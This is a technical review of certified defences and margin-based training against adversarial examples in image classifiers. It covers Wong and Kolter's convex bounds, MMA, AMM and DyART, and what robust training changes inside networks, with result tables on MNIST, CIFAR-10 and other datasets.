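For deeper layers, Wong and Kolter apply Theorem 1 to the hidden units. They treat the input to a ReLU in the second hidden layer as the final output of a truncated network, so $J_\epsilon$ gives a lower bound on that input. The same calculation with the sign reversed gives an upper bound. They use the first layer's bounds to compute the second's, then the bounds from both layers to compute the third's, and so on up to the logits.

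Loose bounds in an early layer make more units uncertain in later layers, so errors can build up quickly. Wong and Kolter compared their bounds with interval arithmetic on a network with random weights and four hidden layers of 100 units each. With a radius of 0.05, the true range of one output was 1.81 to 1.85. The convex set matched this range closely, while interval arithmetic gave a range of −11.68 to 13.47, about 600 times as wide. But at a radius of 0.25, the convex set was also much larger than the true one, because many more ReLUs could change sign.

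Most of the computation goes into these hidden-unit bounds. They require one pass through the network for every input value (784 for an MNIST digit) and one for every uncertain unit. In the worst case, the work grows with the square of the number of hidden units.

### The robust loss

A network with ten classes has nine certified differences $J_j$ per image, one for each wrong class. Theorem 2 turns them into a bound on the loss. Let $J$ be the vector with these nine values and a zero for the true class. Then

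$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big) \;\le\; L(-J,\, y)$$

Feeding $-J$ into the loss in place of the logits gives a value at least as high as the loss under any permitted attack. The theorem requires two properties of the loss, and cross-entropy has both. Adding the same number to every logit must leave the loss unchanged, so we can subtract the true class's logit from all of them. Raising a wrong class's logit must never lower the loss, so we can replace each difference $f_j - f_y$ with its upper bound $-J_j$. The bound assumes that all nine differences reach their worst values at once, even when each would need a different attack. This can inflate the loss, but it does not affect whether an image gets a certificate.

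For the small network, treated as a two-class problem, the ordinary cross-entropy is 0.40 and the true worst-case loss is 0.64. The robust loss is 0.72, and interval arithmetic would give 0.97. Since 0.72 is above $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, there is no certificate yet.

Training minimises the sum of these robust losses with an ordinary optimiser. The bounds $\ell$ and $u$ depend on the weights, so the gradient also includes the effect of a weight change on how tight the certificate is. In the example, lowering the constant in the second hidden unit reduces the loss, because it reduces both the unit's output and its slope $u/(u-\ell)$. Changing that constant from 0 to −0.2 raises the certified margin from −0.05 to 0.05, which makes the input provably robust.

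On MNIST, training with the full radius from the start sometimes got stuck, depending on the initial random weights. Wong and Kolter found that every such run succeeded if they began with a radius of 0.05 and raised it to 0.1 over the first 50 of 100 passes through the data.

### Certified distances and detection

Raising the radius until the smallest $J_j$ reaches zero gives the certified distance. The results for the small network are:

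| Method | Lower bound on the margin at radius 0.3 | Largest radius with a positive margin |
|---|---|---|
| Exact calculation | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Wong and Kolter's bound | −0.05 | 0.283 |
| Interval arithmetic | −0.50 | 0.175 |

Up to a radius of 0.15, neither hidden unit can change sign, so Wong and Kolter's bound is exact. Beyond that, the true worst-case margin falls by 2 per unit of radius, while the bound falls by 3. The same calculation on MNIST gave the certified distances in the previous section.

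Certifying the true class requires a label, which is not available when the network is in use. Wong and Kolter point out that one can test the predicted class instead. If no input within $\epsilon$ of a picture gets a different prediction, the picture can't be an altered copy of one that the network would have classified differently. A system that flags every picture failing this test would catch all adversarial examples within the threat model, along with some unaltered pictures. The error rates on MNIST imply that it would flag between 4.0% and 5.8% of unaltered digits. A picture that passes may still be misclassified, since the network can make the same wrong prediction for every input within $\epsilon$ of it.

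### Results on four datasets

Wong and Kolter tested the method on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes), HAR (smartphone sensor readings labelled with the wearer's activity) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). They used a network with two convolutional layers for the images and a network with one hidden layer of 500 units for HAR.

| Dataset and radius | Training | Clean error | Robust error (PGD) | Certified error |
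|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | normal | 1.07% | 81.68% | 100% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | certified | 1.80% | 4.11% | 5.82% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | normal | 9.36% | 81.85% | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | certified | 21.73% | 31.63% | 34.53% |
| HAR, 0.05 | normal | 4.95% | 63.82% | 81.56% |
| HAR, 0.05 | certified | 7.80% | 21.52% | 21.90% |
| SVHN, 0.01 | normal | 16.01% | 83.43% | 100% |
| SVHN, 0.01 | certified | 20.38% | 33.74% | 40.67% |

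The paper's SVHN results are inconsistent. Its text gives a certified error of 42.09% and a PGD error of 34.52% for the certified network, while its results table has the lower figures shown here.

On every dataset, the certified network's certified error, an upper limit on its error under any attack within the radius, is far below the normal network's error under a single attack, PGD. But the tasks are easy or the radii are small. MNIST pixels are mostly close to black or white, so rounding them would undo many changes of 0.1. The SVHN radius is about 2.6 steps on the 0 to 255 scale, less than a third of the usual 8 for CIFAR-10. The proof still fails for two SVHN images in five.

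The certificates are uninformative for the three normally trained image networks, but after certified training their error bounds are within seven percentage points of the PGD error. Because the loss includes the bound's looseness, training reduces it. In the certified MNIST network, few ReLU inputs could change sign within the radius. Wong and Kolter also solved the linear program exactly on MNIST and found that its minimum nearly matched their faster bound for the certified network, but not for normal or random ones.

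A bound can be tight even when the network classifies poorly. In further runs on HAR, Wong and Kolter raised the training radius step by step. At a radius of 0.25, the certified error (64.47%) was close to the error under FGSM (64.24%), but the clean error had reached 47.66%. At a radius of 1, all three were 81.80%, presumably because the network gave the same answer to every input, which would make its robustness easy to prove.

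Training on MNIST took about five hours on one graphics card, which is between a hundred and a thousand times as long as normal training. Wong and Kolter considered the method infeasible for large photographs like those in ImageNet because it needs a separate pass for every input value.

### A concurrent method based on semidefinite programming

Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang developed a different certificate at the same time, for networks with one hidden layer, in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2018). The margin can fall by at most $\epsilon$ times the largest ℓ1 norm of its gradient within the radius. With one hidden layer, this gradient depends on the input only through which units are active, so they maximise the norm over every combination of active and inactive units, including those that no input produces. This problem is still hard, so they relax it to a semidefinite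 program, a convex problem over matrices. Its solution depends on the weights but not on the image, so one solution per pair of classes covers the whole dataset.

Neither bound is always tighter, as the small network shows. The semidefinite bound is $0.7 - (1+\sqrt{2})\,\epsilon$. At a radius of 0.3 it gives −0.02, slightly better than Wong and Kolter's −0.05, but at 0.15 it gives 0.34, while theirs gives the exact value of 0.40. The two bounds differ much more on trained networks. Raghunathan and colleagues compared two networks with the same 500 hidden units on MNIST at a radius of 0.1. The one trained on their own bound had a PGD error of 15% and a certified error of 35%, but Wong and Kolter's bound could certify only 1% of its test digits. The one trained by Wong and Kolter's method had a PGD error of 22% and a certified error of 26%, which rose to 93% under the semidefinite bound. Training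 had fitted each network to its own bound. These figures don't show which network was more robust, because the true worst-case error lies between 15% and 35% for the first and between 22% and 26% for the second. Wong and Kolter's 5.82% came from a deeper convolutional network, to which the semidefinite method did not apply.

### Random projections

Half a year after the first paper, *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (Wong, Metzen and colleagues, 2018) reduced the computation from quadratic to linear in the size of the network. The terms in $J_\epsilon$ that take the most computation are sums of absolute values, such as $\|\hat\nu_1\|_1$. Computing these sums exactly requires every entry separately, and therefore a pass for every input value.

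They estimate the sum with random numbers from the Cauchy distribution, which looks like a bell curve with very heavy tails. Multiplying each entry of a vector $v$ by an independent standard Cauchy number and adding the products gives a result distributed like a single standard Cauchy number times $\|v\|_1$. Half of standard Cauchy numbers lie between −1 and 1, so half of such results are smaller than $\|v\|_1$ in absolute value. The median of several absolute results therefore estimates $\|v\|_1$. Because the dual network is linear, they can send the random combinations through it directly, without computing the separate entries. The sum over uncertain units needs only one more step, since the positive part of a number is half the sum of the number and its absolute value.

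Wong and colleagues used 50 random combinations in most experiments, but 10 were enough on MNIST. With 10, a pass through the data took less than a minute, compared with about three minutes before (on a different graphics card). The savings grow with the size of the network. On a single convolutional layer, the exact method ran out of memory at about 50,000 hidden units, while the estimate still worked with 4.2 million. The estimate can be too low, so it can't prove that a network is robust. The exact bound is easier to compute after training, when there are no gradients to store.

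The second paper also extended the method to residual networks, in which some connections skip layers. Wong and colleagues derived a dual for each type of operation, so a program can assemble the dual of a whole network from these parts. A skip connection stays in the dual network but runs in the opposite direction.

This allowed certified training on CIFAR-10. With an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, a residual network with about 107,000 hidden units reached a clean error of 31.72% and a certified error of 46.11%, compared with a previous best certified error of 80%. Each pass through the data took 28 minutes. At a radius of 8/255, the clean error was 71.33% and the certified error was 78.22%. On MNIST, a larger network reduced the certified error from 5.82% to 3.67%. Size explains only part of this improvement, because the original small network reached 4.48% when trained again with the exact bound.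 The small network probably improved because the new training schedule used a smaller starting radius and a decreasing step size.

### Cascades

Wong and colleagues observed that the term $\epsilon\|\hat\nu_1\|_1$ penalises weights so strongly that many become exactly zero, leaving much of a large network unused. They tried to address this by training a cascade of networks. After training each network, they removed the training examples it could certify and trained the next network on the rest. At test time, the cascade returns the prediction of the first network that can certify its own answer.

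On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, a cascade of residual networks lowered the certified error from 46.11% to 36.41% and raised the clean error from 31.72% to 35.93%. On MNIST, a cascade of small networks lowered the certified error from 4.99% to 3.13%, while the clean error more than doubled, from 1.37% to 3.13%. Wong and colleagues expected the clean error to rise, because a cascade brings the two error rates closer together.

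A more serious problem is that the certified figures for cascades, 36.41% on CIFAR-10 and 3.13% on MNIST, are not true upper bounds on the error under attack. Suppose the first network certifies a picture of a cat. An attacker can alter the picture within the radius so that the first network still predicts "cat" but can no longer certify it. The altered picture then goes to the second network, which may certify it as a dog. The first certificate guarantees the first network's prediction, but not that the cascade will use it. The single-network results, 46.11% on CIFAR-10 and 3.67% on MNIST, do not have this problem.

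## Maximising the margin with attacks

Certified training and PGD training both apply one perturbation radius, chosen in advance, to every image. But some images lie much closer to a decision boundary than others. A radius that suits a clear photograph of a ship may be too large for a blurred photograph of a cat that looks like a dog. Several methods therefore try to enlarge each image's distance margin directly, using an attack to estimate its current size.

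### When a fixed radius enlarges the margin

Ding and colleagues analysed how worst-case training with a fixed radius affects the distance margin $d$ of a single image. Let $v$ be the image's worst-case margin before a weight update, and let $D$ be the distance to the nearest point with a logit margin of $v$ or less. At least one such point lies within the radius. If the update raises the worst-case margin above $v$, no such point remains within the radius, so $D$ grows.

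If ε is smaller than $d$, then $v$ is positive. The nearest mistake has a logit margin of zero, which is below $v$, so $D$ cannot exceed $d$. Training therefore raises a lower bound on the distance margin. The margin may still shrink, but not below ε.

If ε is larger than $d$, then $v$ is negative, and every point with a logit margin that low is already misclassified. $D$ is then at least $d$, so training raises only an upper bound on $d$, which does not guarantee a larger margin. The two distances coincide only when ε equals $d$, and only then must the update enlarge the margin.

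The linear classifier from the section on margins shows that the worst-case loss can improve while the distance margin shrinks. With weights (2, −1), the input (1, 0.5) has a distance margin of 0.5 and, at a radius of 0.6, a worst-case margin of −0.3. Changing the weights to (0.25, −0.25) raises the worst-case margin to −0.175 and lowers the worst-case loss from 0.85 to 0.78. The upper bound $D$ rises from 0.6 to 0.85, but the distance margin falls from 0.5 to 0.25, so the input is easier to attack.

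Cross-entropy fits this analysis if one replaces the highest wrong logit with a smooth version of the maximum:

$$s(x,y) = f_y(x) - \log \sum_{j \ne y} e^{f_j(x)}$$

Cross-entropy equals $\log(1+e^{-s})$, where $s$ is the soft logit margin, so lowering the cross-entropy at a point raises the soft margin there. The soft margin is zero where the true class has probability one half. A perturbed image reaches this soft boundary no later than the real decision boundary, so the distance to the soft boundary is a lower bound on the distance margin.

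To test whether PGD training does little to enlarge small margins, Ding and colleagues tracked 500 CIFAR-10 training images, using a 1,000-step attack to estimate their ℓ2 margins. After PGD training with a radius of 2.5, 37.8% of the images had margins below 0.05, compared with 20.4% after training with their own method. PGD training also left some images with margins above 2.5, and other researchers argue that such excess margins reduce accuracy.

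A large radius can also make training fail. At an ℓ∞ radius of 24/255, PGD training produced a clean error of 89.10%, about the same as random guessing among ten classes. When Ding and colleagues instead raised the radius from zero to 24/255 over the first 50 passes through the data, the clean error was 41.64%. Wong and Kolter had needed a similar warm-up on MNIST, perhaps for the same reason.

### MMA training

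Max-margin adversarial (MMA) training, the method that Ding and colleagues propose, uses each image's own distance margin as its radius. The objective is

$$\min_\theta \sum_{\text{correct}} \max\{0,\; d_{\max} - d(x_i, y_i)\} \;+\; \beta \sum_{\text{wrong}} \ell(f_\theta(x_j), y_j)$$

The first sum rewards larger margins on correctly classified images, but an image stops contributing once its margin exceeds $d_{\max}$. Misclassified images have no margin to enlarge, so they contribute an ordinary loss weighted by β.

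Differentiating $d$ looks difficult, because the set of successful attacks changes with the weights and Danskin's theorem does not cover that case. Ding and colleagues prove that one can nevertheless enlarge the margin by lowering the loss at the nearest mistake. If this point is unique, a small update that makes the network classify it correctly pushes the boundary beyond it, and the nearest mistake is then farther away. On CIFAR-10, one training step works as follows:

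1. Separate the images in the batch that the network classifies correctly from those it gets wrong.
2. Run ten steps of PGD on each correct image, with the radius stored for that image on the previous pass through the data.
3. Keep the direction of the resulting change and adjust its length until the soft logit margin is zero. If PGD failed, search outwards, to at most 1.05 times the cap. If it succeeded, search inwards. Store the new length for the next pass.
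4. Discard the altered image if the length has reached the cap.
5. Update the weights using the cross-entropy of the misclassified images, one third of the cross-entropy of the unaltered correct images, and two thirds of the cross-entropy of the altered ones.

The search in step 3 finds a point on the soft boundary but not necessarily the nearest one, so it may overestimate the distance.

Step 5 includes the loss on unaltered correct images to help the attack. Without it, the loss hardly changed between an image and its altered copy, which gave PGD little to follow. One network trained without it had a robust error of 46.30% under PGD attacks on itself at 8/255, but 53.69% once Ding and colleagues added attacks computed on other networks. Including the clean loss narrowed this gap from 7.39 to 3.02 percentage points. It also raised the clean error from 13.89% to 15.64%, even though it rewards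 accuracy on clean images. Ding and colleagues explain that this term made the training attacks stronger, and so put more weight on robustness.

### MMA compared with PGD training

In the CIFAR-10 comparison, each image was tested with ten PGD attacks on the network under test and 310 that Ding and colleagues had computed on other networks. An image counts as an error if any of these attacks succeeded. The last column averages the robust error over eight radii from 4/255 to 32/255.

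| Training (radius or cap, in steps of 1/255) | Clean error | Robust error at 8/255 | Robust error at 16/255 | Average robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 8 | 14.86% | 53.53% | 87.67% | 79.97% |
| PGD, 16 | 31.14% | 53.91% | 77.27% | 76.79% |
| PGD, 24 | 89.10% | 89.66% | 90.00% | 90.17% |
| PGD, rising to 24 | 41.64% | 58.87% | 76.24% | 77.45% |
| MMA, 12 | 11.41% | 56.58% | 88.55% | 80.85% |
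| MMA, 32 | 15.64% | 52.82% | 81.09% | 77.49% |
| TRADES | 15.08% | 47.08% | 81.77% | 76.35% |

MMA is much less sensitive to its setting than PGD training. No network here comes close to withstanding attacks of 32/255, but a cap of that size does no harm, because images that cannot reach it keep smaller radii. Compared with PGD training at 8/255, MMA with this cap has almost the same clean error and the same robust error at 8/255. Its robust error is 6.6 points lower at 16/255 and about 3 points higher at 4/255. TRADES, a variant of adversarial training with separate terms for accuracy and robustness, has a slightly lower clean error than this MMA network and a much lower robust error at 8/255. Ding and colleagues downloaded the TRADES network instead of training it themselves, so the comparison may not be like for like.

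MMA's advantage over PGD training has not held up under a stronger test. In *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023) retrained both methods on a wider network and used AutoAttack, a standard test that combines four attacks, one of which needs no gradients. At 8/255, MMA had a robust error of 55.98% and PGD training 46.80%. MMA also did worse on clean images and at all four other radii, including 16/255. Xu and colleagues were promoting a rival method, but both MMA and PGD training were baselines, so they had no obvious reason to favour PGD training. Compared with the earlier result, PGD training did far better in their set-up and MMA did slightly worse.

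### Larger margins and clean error

MMA raises clean error compared with normal training, so it does not support the old idea that large margins reduce ordinary overfitting. Yan, Guo and Zhang (2019) try to reduce such overfitting by enlarging margins in *Adversarial Margin Maximization Networks*. Their method, AMM, keeps the normal loss on clean images and adds a regulariser, a term that favours large ℓ2 distance margins.

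AMM estimates the distance with DeepFool, an attack that treats the network as linear at the current point and jumps to where the linear version has its boundary. For two classes separated by the sign of $f$, one jump is

$$r = -\frac{f(x)}{\|\nabla f(x)\|_2^2}\,\nabla f(x)$$

The attack repeats this up to six times, and the length of the total change estimates the distance margin. Every jump is a formula in the weights, so Yan and colleagues can differentiate the length. This requires gradients of gradients, since $\nabla f$ also depends on the weights. If training treats $\nabla f$ as a constant, it can raise the logits without accounting for the network also becoming steeper, which may cancel the gain in distance. On MNIST, a network with two hidden layers had a clean error of 1.79% after normal training, 1.46% with AMM when $\nabla f$ was constant, and 0.90% with the full gradient.

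The choice of images matters just as much. Rewarding the average distance equally on all images raised the error to 2.26%. For a linear classifier with the same number of examples in each class, this reward alone makes the boundary perpendicular to the line between the class centres, even if the boundary then passes close to some examples. AMM selects a correctly classified image only if it has the smallest margin of its class in the batch and is among the 20% with the smallest margins overall. The penalty is $e^{-c\|\Delta\|}$, where Δ is the estimated change and $c$ is a positive constant, so it shrinks as the margin grows. For misclassified images, the regulariser rewards a shorter distance to the correct class.

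Yan and colleagues compared AMM with normal training on 24 combinations of dataset and network, and AMM had the lower clean error in all of them. The table shows some of these results, with the average margin DeepFool estimated on test images.

| Dataset | Network | Clean error, normal | Clean error, AMM | Margin, normal | Margin, AMM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | two hidden layers | 1.79% | 0.90% | 0.76 | 1.90 |
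| MNIST | LeNet | 0.87% | 0.56% | 1.07 | 2.21 |
| CIFAR-10 | LeNet | 14.93% | 13.87% | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-56 | 5.96% | 5.75% | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| CIFAR-100 | NIN | 37.75% | 34.49% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-56 | 26.70% | 26.54% | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| SVHN | ResNet-56 | 1.72% | 1.63% | 0.54 | 1.04 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 23.85% | 23.54% | 0.82 | 1.74 |

Accuracy on the training images stayed about the same, so the lower test error means a smaller generalisation gap. The effect is strongest where overfitting is most likely. AMM had a test error of 1.54% when trained on 20,000 MNIST images, compared with 1.8% for normal training on all 60,000. When 55,000 of the 60,000 training images had random labels, the error was below 10% with AMM and above 40% without it, so the network trained with AMM could not have memorised those labels.

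On large modern networks the gains are small. Doubling the margin of the CIFAR-10 ResNet-56 reduced its errors by 21 on 10,000 test images, and Yan and colleagues report the spread over repeated runs only for MNIST. In most of the larger experiments they started AMM from an already trained network, so some of the improvement may come from the additional training. One pass through the data with AMM took 6 to 14 times as long as in normal training.

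Still, 24 improvements out of 24 are unlikely to be due to chance, and the results with random labels are too large to be explained that way. A larger margin can accompany less ordinary overfitting. Yan and colleagues attribute MMA's higher clean error to its use of the average margin. Their MNIST result is consistent with this explanation, but the two methods differ in too many other ways for the comparison to establish the cause.

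### How DyART controls the boundary

An update that helps one image can hurt another, because all images share the same weights. Xu and colleagues measured how often this happens by calculating the speed at which the boundary moves away from each image. Let $\hat x$ be the nearest boundary point to an image and $\theta'$ the rate at which training changes the weights. The distance margin then changes at the rate

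$$\text{speed} = \frac{\nabla_\theta\, m(\hat x, y) \cdot \theta'}{\|\nabla_x\, m(\hat x, y)\|_*}$$

The numerator is how fast the logit margin at $\hat x$ rises during training, and the denominator is how steeply the margin changes with distance. If the margin rises by 0.2 per unit of time and has a slope of 4, the boundary moves away from the image at a speed of 0.05. A negative speed means the boundary is moving towards the image.

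They applied one update of PGD training, at 8/255, to a partly trained normal network and to a partly trained robust one. The decision boundary moved closer to 28.8% of the correctly classified images with distance margins below 8/255 in the first network, and to 29.4% in the second, even though the update used those images. Some of this may come from the upper-bound problem that Ding and colleagues described, and some may come from real conflict between images. The measurement does not separate the two, and it covers only one batch.

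Dynamics-aware robust training (DyART), Xu and colleagues' own method, adds a penalty on small distance margins $R$ to the normal loss:

$$h(R) = \begin{cases} \frac{1}{\alpha}\,e^{-\alpha R} & \text{if } R < r_0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The penalty falls most steeply at small margins, so moving the boundary away from a vulnerable image reduces it more than moving the boundary the same distance from a safer one. The cap $r_0$ was 16/255 in the main CIFAR-10 experiments. The speed formula also gives the exact gradient of $R$, including the division by steepness that MMA leaves out. DyART saves computation by measuring distances to a soft boundary, so an attack step needs one gradient instead of one per class. DyART starts with ten passes of normal training because only correctly classified images have a margin.

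On the partly trained normal network, DyART reduced the share of the most vulnerable images (margins below 4/255) that the boundary approached from 29.2% to 15.3%. After full training, its robust error under AutoAttack at 8/255 was 45.31%, compared with 46.80% for PGD training and 45.72% for TRADES. Its clean error was 14.45%, almost the same as PGD training (14.35%) and well below TRADES (17.08%). TRADES did better at 12/255 and 16/255.

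The emphasis on small margins explains little of this improvement. With $\alpha = 3$, the main CIFAR-10 setting, an image at the boundary gets only about 1.2 times the weight of one at the cap. In another experiment, with a different normalisation layer, Xu and colleagues removed the emphasis by setting $\alpha$ to zero. The robust error at 8/255 was 50.35%, against 49.97% with $\alpha = 8$ and 53.73% for PGD training. The emphasis did lower the clean error, from 16.15% to 14.36%. Extra training images from a generative model helped far more than any of these choices, reducing DyART's robust error to 36.11% and its clean error to 6.31%.

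Giving some images more weight in training can also make a model less robust. Xu and colleagues tested GAIRAT, which gives more weight to images that an attack can fool in fewer steps. Its robust error at 8/255 was 61.84%, about 15 percentage points higher than with ordinary PGD training. The number of steps is apparently a poor substitute for the distance to the decision boundary.

### An independent test of DyART

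In *Does simple trump complex?*, Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025) investigated which parts of DyART matter. They started from a simpler margin loss by Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues, which estimates the distance with a single DeepFool jump and treats the steepness in that estimate as a constant. They then added parts of DyART, including burn-in (an initial period of normal training), the exponential penalty, and a more accurate attack for measuring distance. All their networks were VGG-16, an older and smaller design than the one Xu and colleagues used, and the attack radius was 8/255. The table shows each method's best version under APGD-CE, an improved PGD attack on the cross-entropy loss and one of the four attacks in AutoAttack.

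| Training | Clean error | Robust error, APGD-CE | Robust error, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10.76% | 100% | 100% |
| Simple margin loss | 12.65% | 85.71% | 100% |
| with burn-in | 13.56% | 72.36% | 100% |
| with burn-in and exponential penalty | 16.40% | 50.74% | 99.87% |
| with accurate distances | 14.76% | 94.60% | 100% |
| DyART | 27.19% | 66.48% | 66.76% |

With more accurate distance measurements, the simple loss's robust error under APGD-CE rose to 94.60%, the highest of any margin loss in the table.

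The network trained with the exponential penalty fails on almost every image under AutoAttack, even though its robust error under APGD-CE is 50.74%, lower than DyART's. A likely explanation is that the simple loss treats steepness as a constant, so training can reduce the loss by making the logits larger without necessarily moving the boundary. Once the logits are very large, cross-entropy and its gradient are both close to zero, and APGD-CE has almost no gradient to follow.

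Brooks and colleagues conclude that burn-in and the exponential penalty greatly improve robustness, and that measuring distances more accurately does not. Both conclusions rest on tests with APGD-CE, and the AutoAttack results undercut them, because no version of the simple loss was robust to AutoAttack. Their other conclusion, that the exact gradient of the margin matters most, is more plausible, since DyART was the only method that used it and the only one that withstood AutoAttack. But DyART also included all the other parts, and Brooks and colleagues did not test the exact gradient separately.

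DyART's robust error barely changed between the two attacks, which is good evidence that its robustness is real. Brooks and colleagues did not train a network with PGD for comparison, so their results do not show whether DyART works better than PGD training.

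## How worst-case training changes the learned network

A network whose decision boundary lies farther from the data also works differently inside. Some differences follow from the worst-case objective and should appear whenever training succeeds. Researchers have observed others only in particular networks, and those may depend on the data or the network's design.

### Robust and non-robust features

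In a linear classifier, the objective determines which input values training should use. Suppose an input value averages $\mu$ on images with label +1 and $-\mu$ on images with label −1, and the classifier gives it a weight $w$. The value adds $w\mu$ to the average margin. An attacker with an ℓ∞ limit of $\epsilon$ can reduce the margin by $\epsilon|w|$, so the value can raise the average worst-case margin only if $|\mu|$ exceeds $\epsilon$. At a radius of 0.2, a value with $\mu = 0.1$ and a weight of 1 raises the ordinary margin by 0.1 but lowers the worst-case margin by 0.1.

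*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) compared normal and adversarial training of a linear classifier that tells 5s from 7s in MNIST. Normal training gave some weight even to pixels that were only weakly correlated with the label, while adversarial training gave no weight to pixels below a certain correlation. Normal training also produced a robust classifier when it could use only the well-correlated pixels.

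Deep networks do not work on single pixels, so the idea needs a broader definition. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. With labels of +1 and −1, the conditions for a useful and a robust feature are

$$\text{useful: } \mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big] > 0, \qquad \text{robust: } \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

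A useful feature that fails the robust condition is called non-robust. It helps predict the labels of unaltered images, but an attacker can cancel or reverse its correlation with the label.

To test whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which nearly every label looks wrong. They chose a target class for each CIFAR-10 training image and altered the image with 100 steps of PGD to make a normally trained network predict that class. The change had an ℓ2 length of at most 0.5, too small for a person to notice. They labelled each altered image with its target class, trained a new network on these images in the normal way, and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled images.

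With random target classes, the new network classified 63.3% of the test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. In another version, the target was always the next class on the list, so every cat was labelled "deer". The new network still classified 43.7% of the test images correctly, whereas a network that had learned the visible features of the training images would have called cats deer and got almost everything wrong. On nine broad groups of ImageNet classes, accuracy was 87.9% with random targets and 64.4% with next-class targets.

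The result with fixed targets is the stronger evidence. When Ilyas and colleagues computed the changes on an adversarially trained network instead, random targets gave 25.2% and fixed targets 5.8%. Small changes to robust features can therefore carry some information about a random target, which may account for part of the 63.3%. They cannot explain the 43.7% with fixed targets, because there the robust features still mostly indicate the wrong class.

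A further experiment shows that adversarially trained networks rely less on non-robust features. For each training image, Ilyas and colleagues altered an unrelated image until it produced nearly the same values as the training image in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network. The altered image has the features of the training image that this network uses, but lacks most of the others. They then trained a new network on the altered images without adversarial attacks. As a control, they repeated the procedure with a normally trained network in place of the adversarially trained one.

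| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean error | Robust error, ℓ2 radius 0.25 | Robust error, ℓ2 radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4.75% | 95.51% | 100% |
| Adversarial | 9.17% | 17.52% | 29.10% |
| Normal, on images filtered by an adversarially trained network | 14.60% | 51.80% | 78.15% |
| Normal, on images filtered by a normally trained network | 12.32% | 99.18% | 100% |

Changing only the data almost halved the robust error at a radius of 0.25, but much of the robustness was still lost, partly because of a generalisation gap. In a version that started from random noise instead of unrelated images, the robust error was 22.67% on the filtered training images, 37.51% on filtered test images and 51.73% on ordinary test images.

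Non-robust features do not account for every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues note that Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that do not exploit these features, and that a network cannot learn to classify from them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) introduces the term "adversarial bugs" for such examples, which come from blind spots in a particular set of weights.

### Input gradients

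If a network relies on features that a person can see, its gradients should reflect them. Tsipras and colleagues computed the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel and displayed the gradients as pictures, for networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a restricted set of ImageNet classes. The pictures look like noise for normally trained networks but show edges and outlines of the object for adversarially trained ones. Tsipras and colleagues call these experiments exploratory, and they offer only visual evidence, without measuring the size of the effect.

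They also ran PGD with much larger limits than in training, such as an ℓ2 change of 4.7 on CIFAR-10, about 15 times the training radius. The altered images often looked like real members of another class when the network was adversarially trained, and like noisy copies of the original when it was not. This is some evidence against masked gradients in the adversarially trained network, since following its gradient leads to a meaningful change.

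The worst-case objective does not guarantee such gradients in a deep network, but Ilyas and colleagues prove a related result for two classes with Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions. Suppose each image consists of two numbers with variances 1 and 0.01, and the class centres are at (1, 0.2) and (−1, −0.2). The best classifier divides each coordinate of the centre by its variance, which gives weights proportional to (1, 20). It relies mainly on the second number, which separates the classes well but whose sign an attacker can flip with a small change.

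For small enough ℓ2 radii, worst-case training (in a slightly relaxed form) finds the same centres but replaces each variance $\sigma^2$ by

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2} + \frac{1}{\lambda} + \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{\lambda} + \frac{\sigma^4}{4}}$$

where $\lambda$ falls as the radius grows. With $\lambda = 4$, the variances become 1.46 and 0.31, and the weights become proportional to (0.69, 0.66). The angle between the gradient and the line joining the class centres falls from 76° to 32°. A change along the gradient then moves an image more directly towards the other class.

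But too much robustness can make the input gradients worse. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, compared input gradients with an estimate of the direction in which images become more probable under the data distribution. For all three robust training objectives they tried, the similarity rose with robustness up to an intermediate level, then fell. On small ImageNet images, excessively robust networks also lost accuracy.

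### Curvature of the loss

Gradients describe the loss only very close to an image. Curvature is how quickly they change as the image changes, and it determines how far a single gradient can guide an attacker. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) measured curvature before and after fine-tuning normally trained networks on adversarial examples. They used CIFAR-10 and SVHN, averaging over 100 test images from each. Because the logits of a ReLU network are exactly linear over tiny distances, they compared gradients at points a small but finite distance apart.

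Curvature fell sharply on both datasets, although the size of the drop appears only in a plot. Attacks on the CIFAR-10 network give an indirect measure of curvature, because one step finds an attack almost as good as twenty steps do when the loss is close to linear within the attack radius. At an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255, the original network had a robust error of 62.0% under one-step FGSM and 99.8% under 20 steps of PGD. After fine-tuning, these fell to 39.0% and 43.1%.

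Low curvature also helps robustness directly if the gradient stays the same. Suppose the loss has to rise by 1 to cause a mistake and its slope is 1 in the steepest direction. If the loss is linear, the attacker must move the input a distance of 1. With a curvature of 4 in that direction, the loss rises by $r + 2r^2$ over a distance $r$, so a distance of 0.5 is enough.

Part of the flattening follows from the training objective. If the loss stays between 0 and $L$ everywhere within radius $\epsilon$ of an image, its average curvature along a line through the image, from one edge of that region to the other, cannot exceed $2L/\epsilon^2$. This limit is useful only when the worst-case loss is small, and training controls that loss only on the training images. The objective therefore does not guarantee the drop in curvature observed on test images, 43% of which the network still failed on under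 attack.

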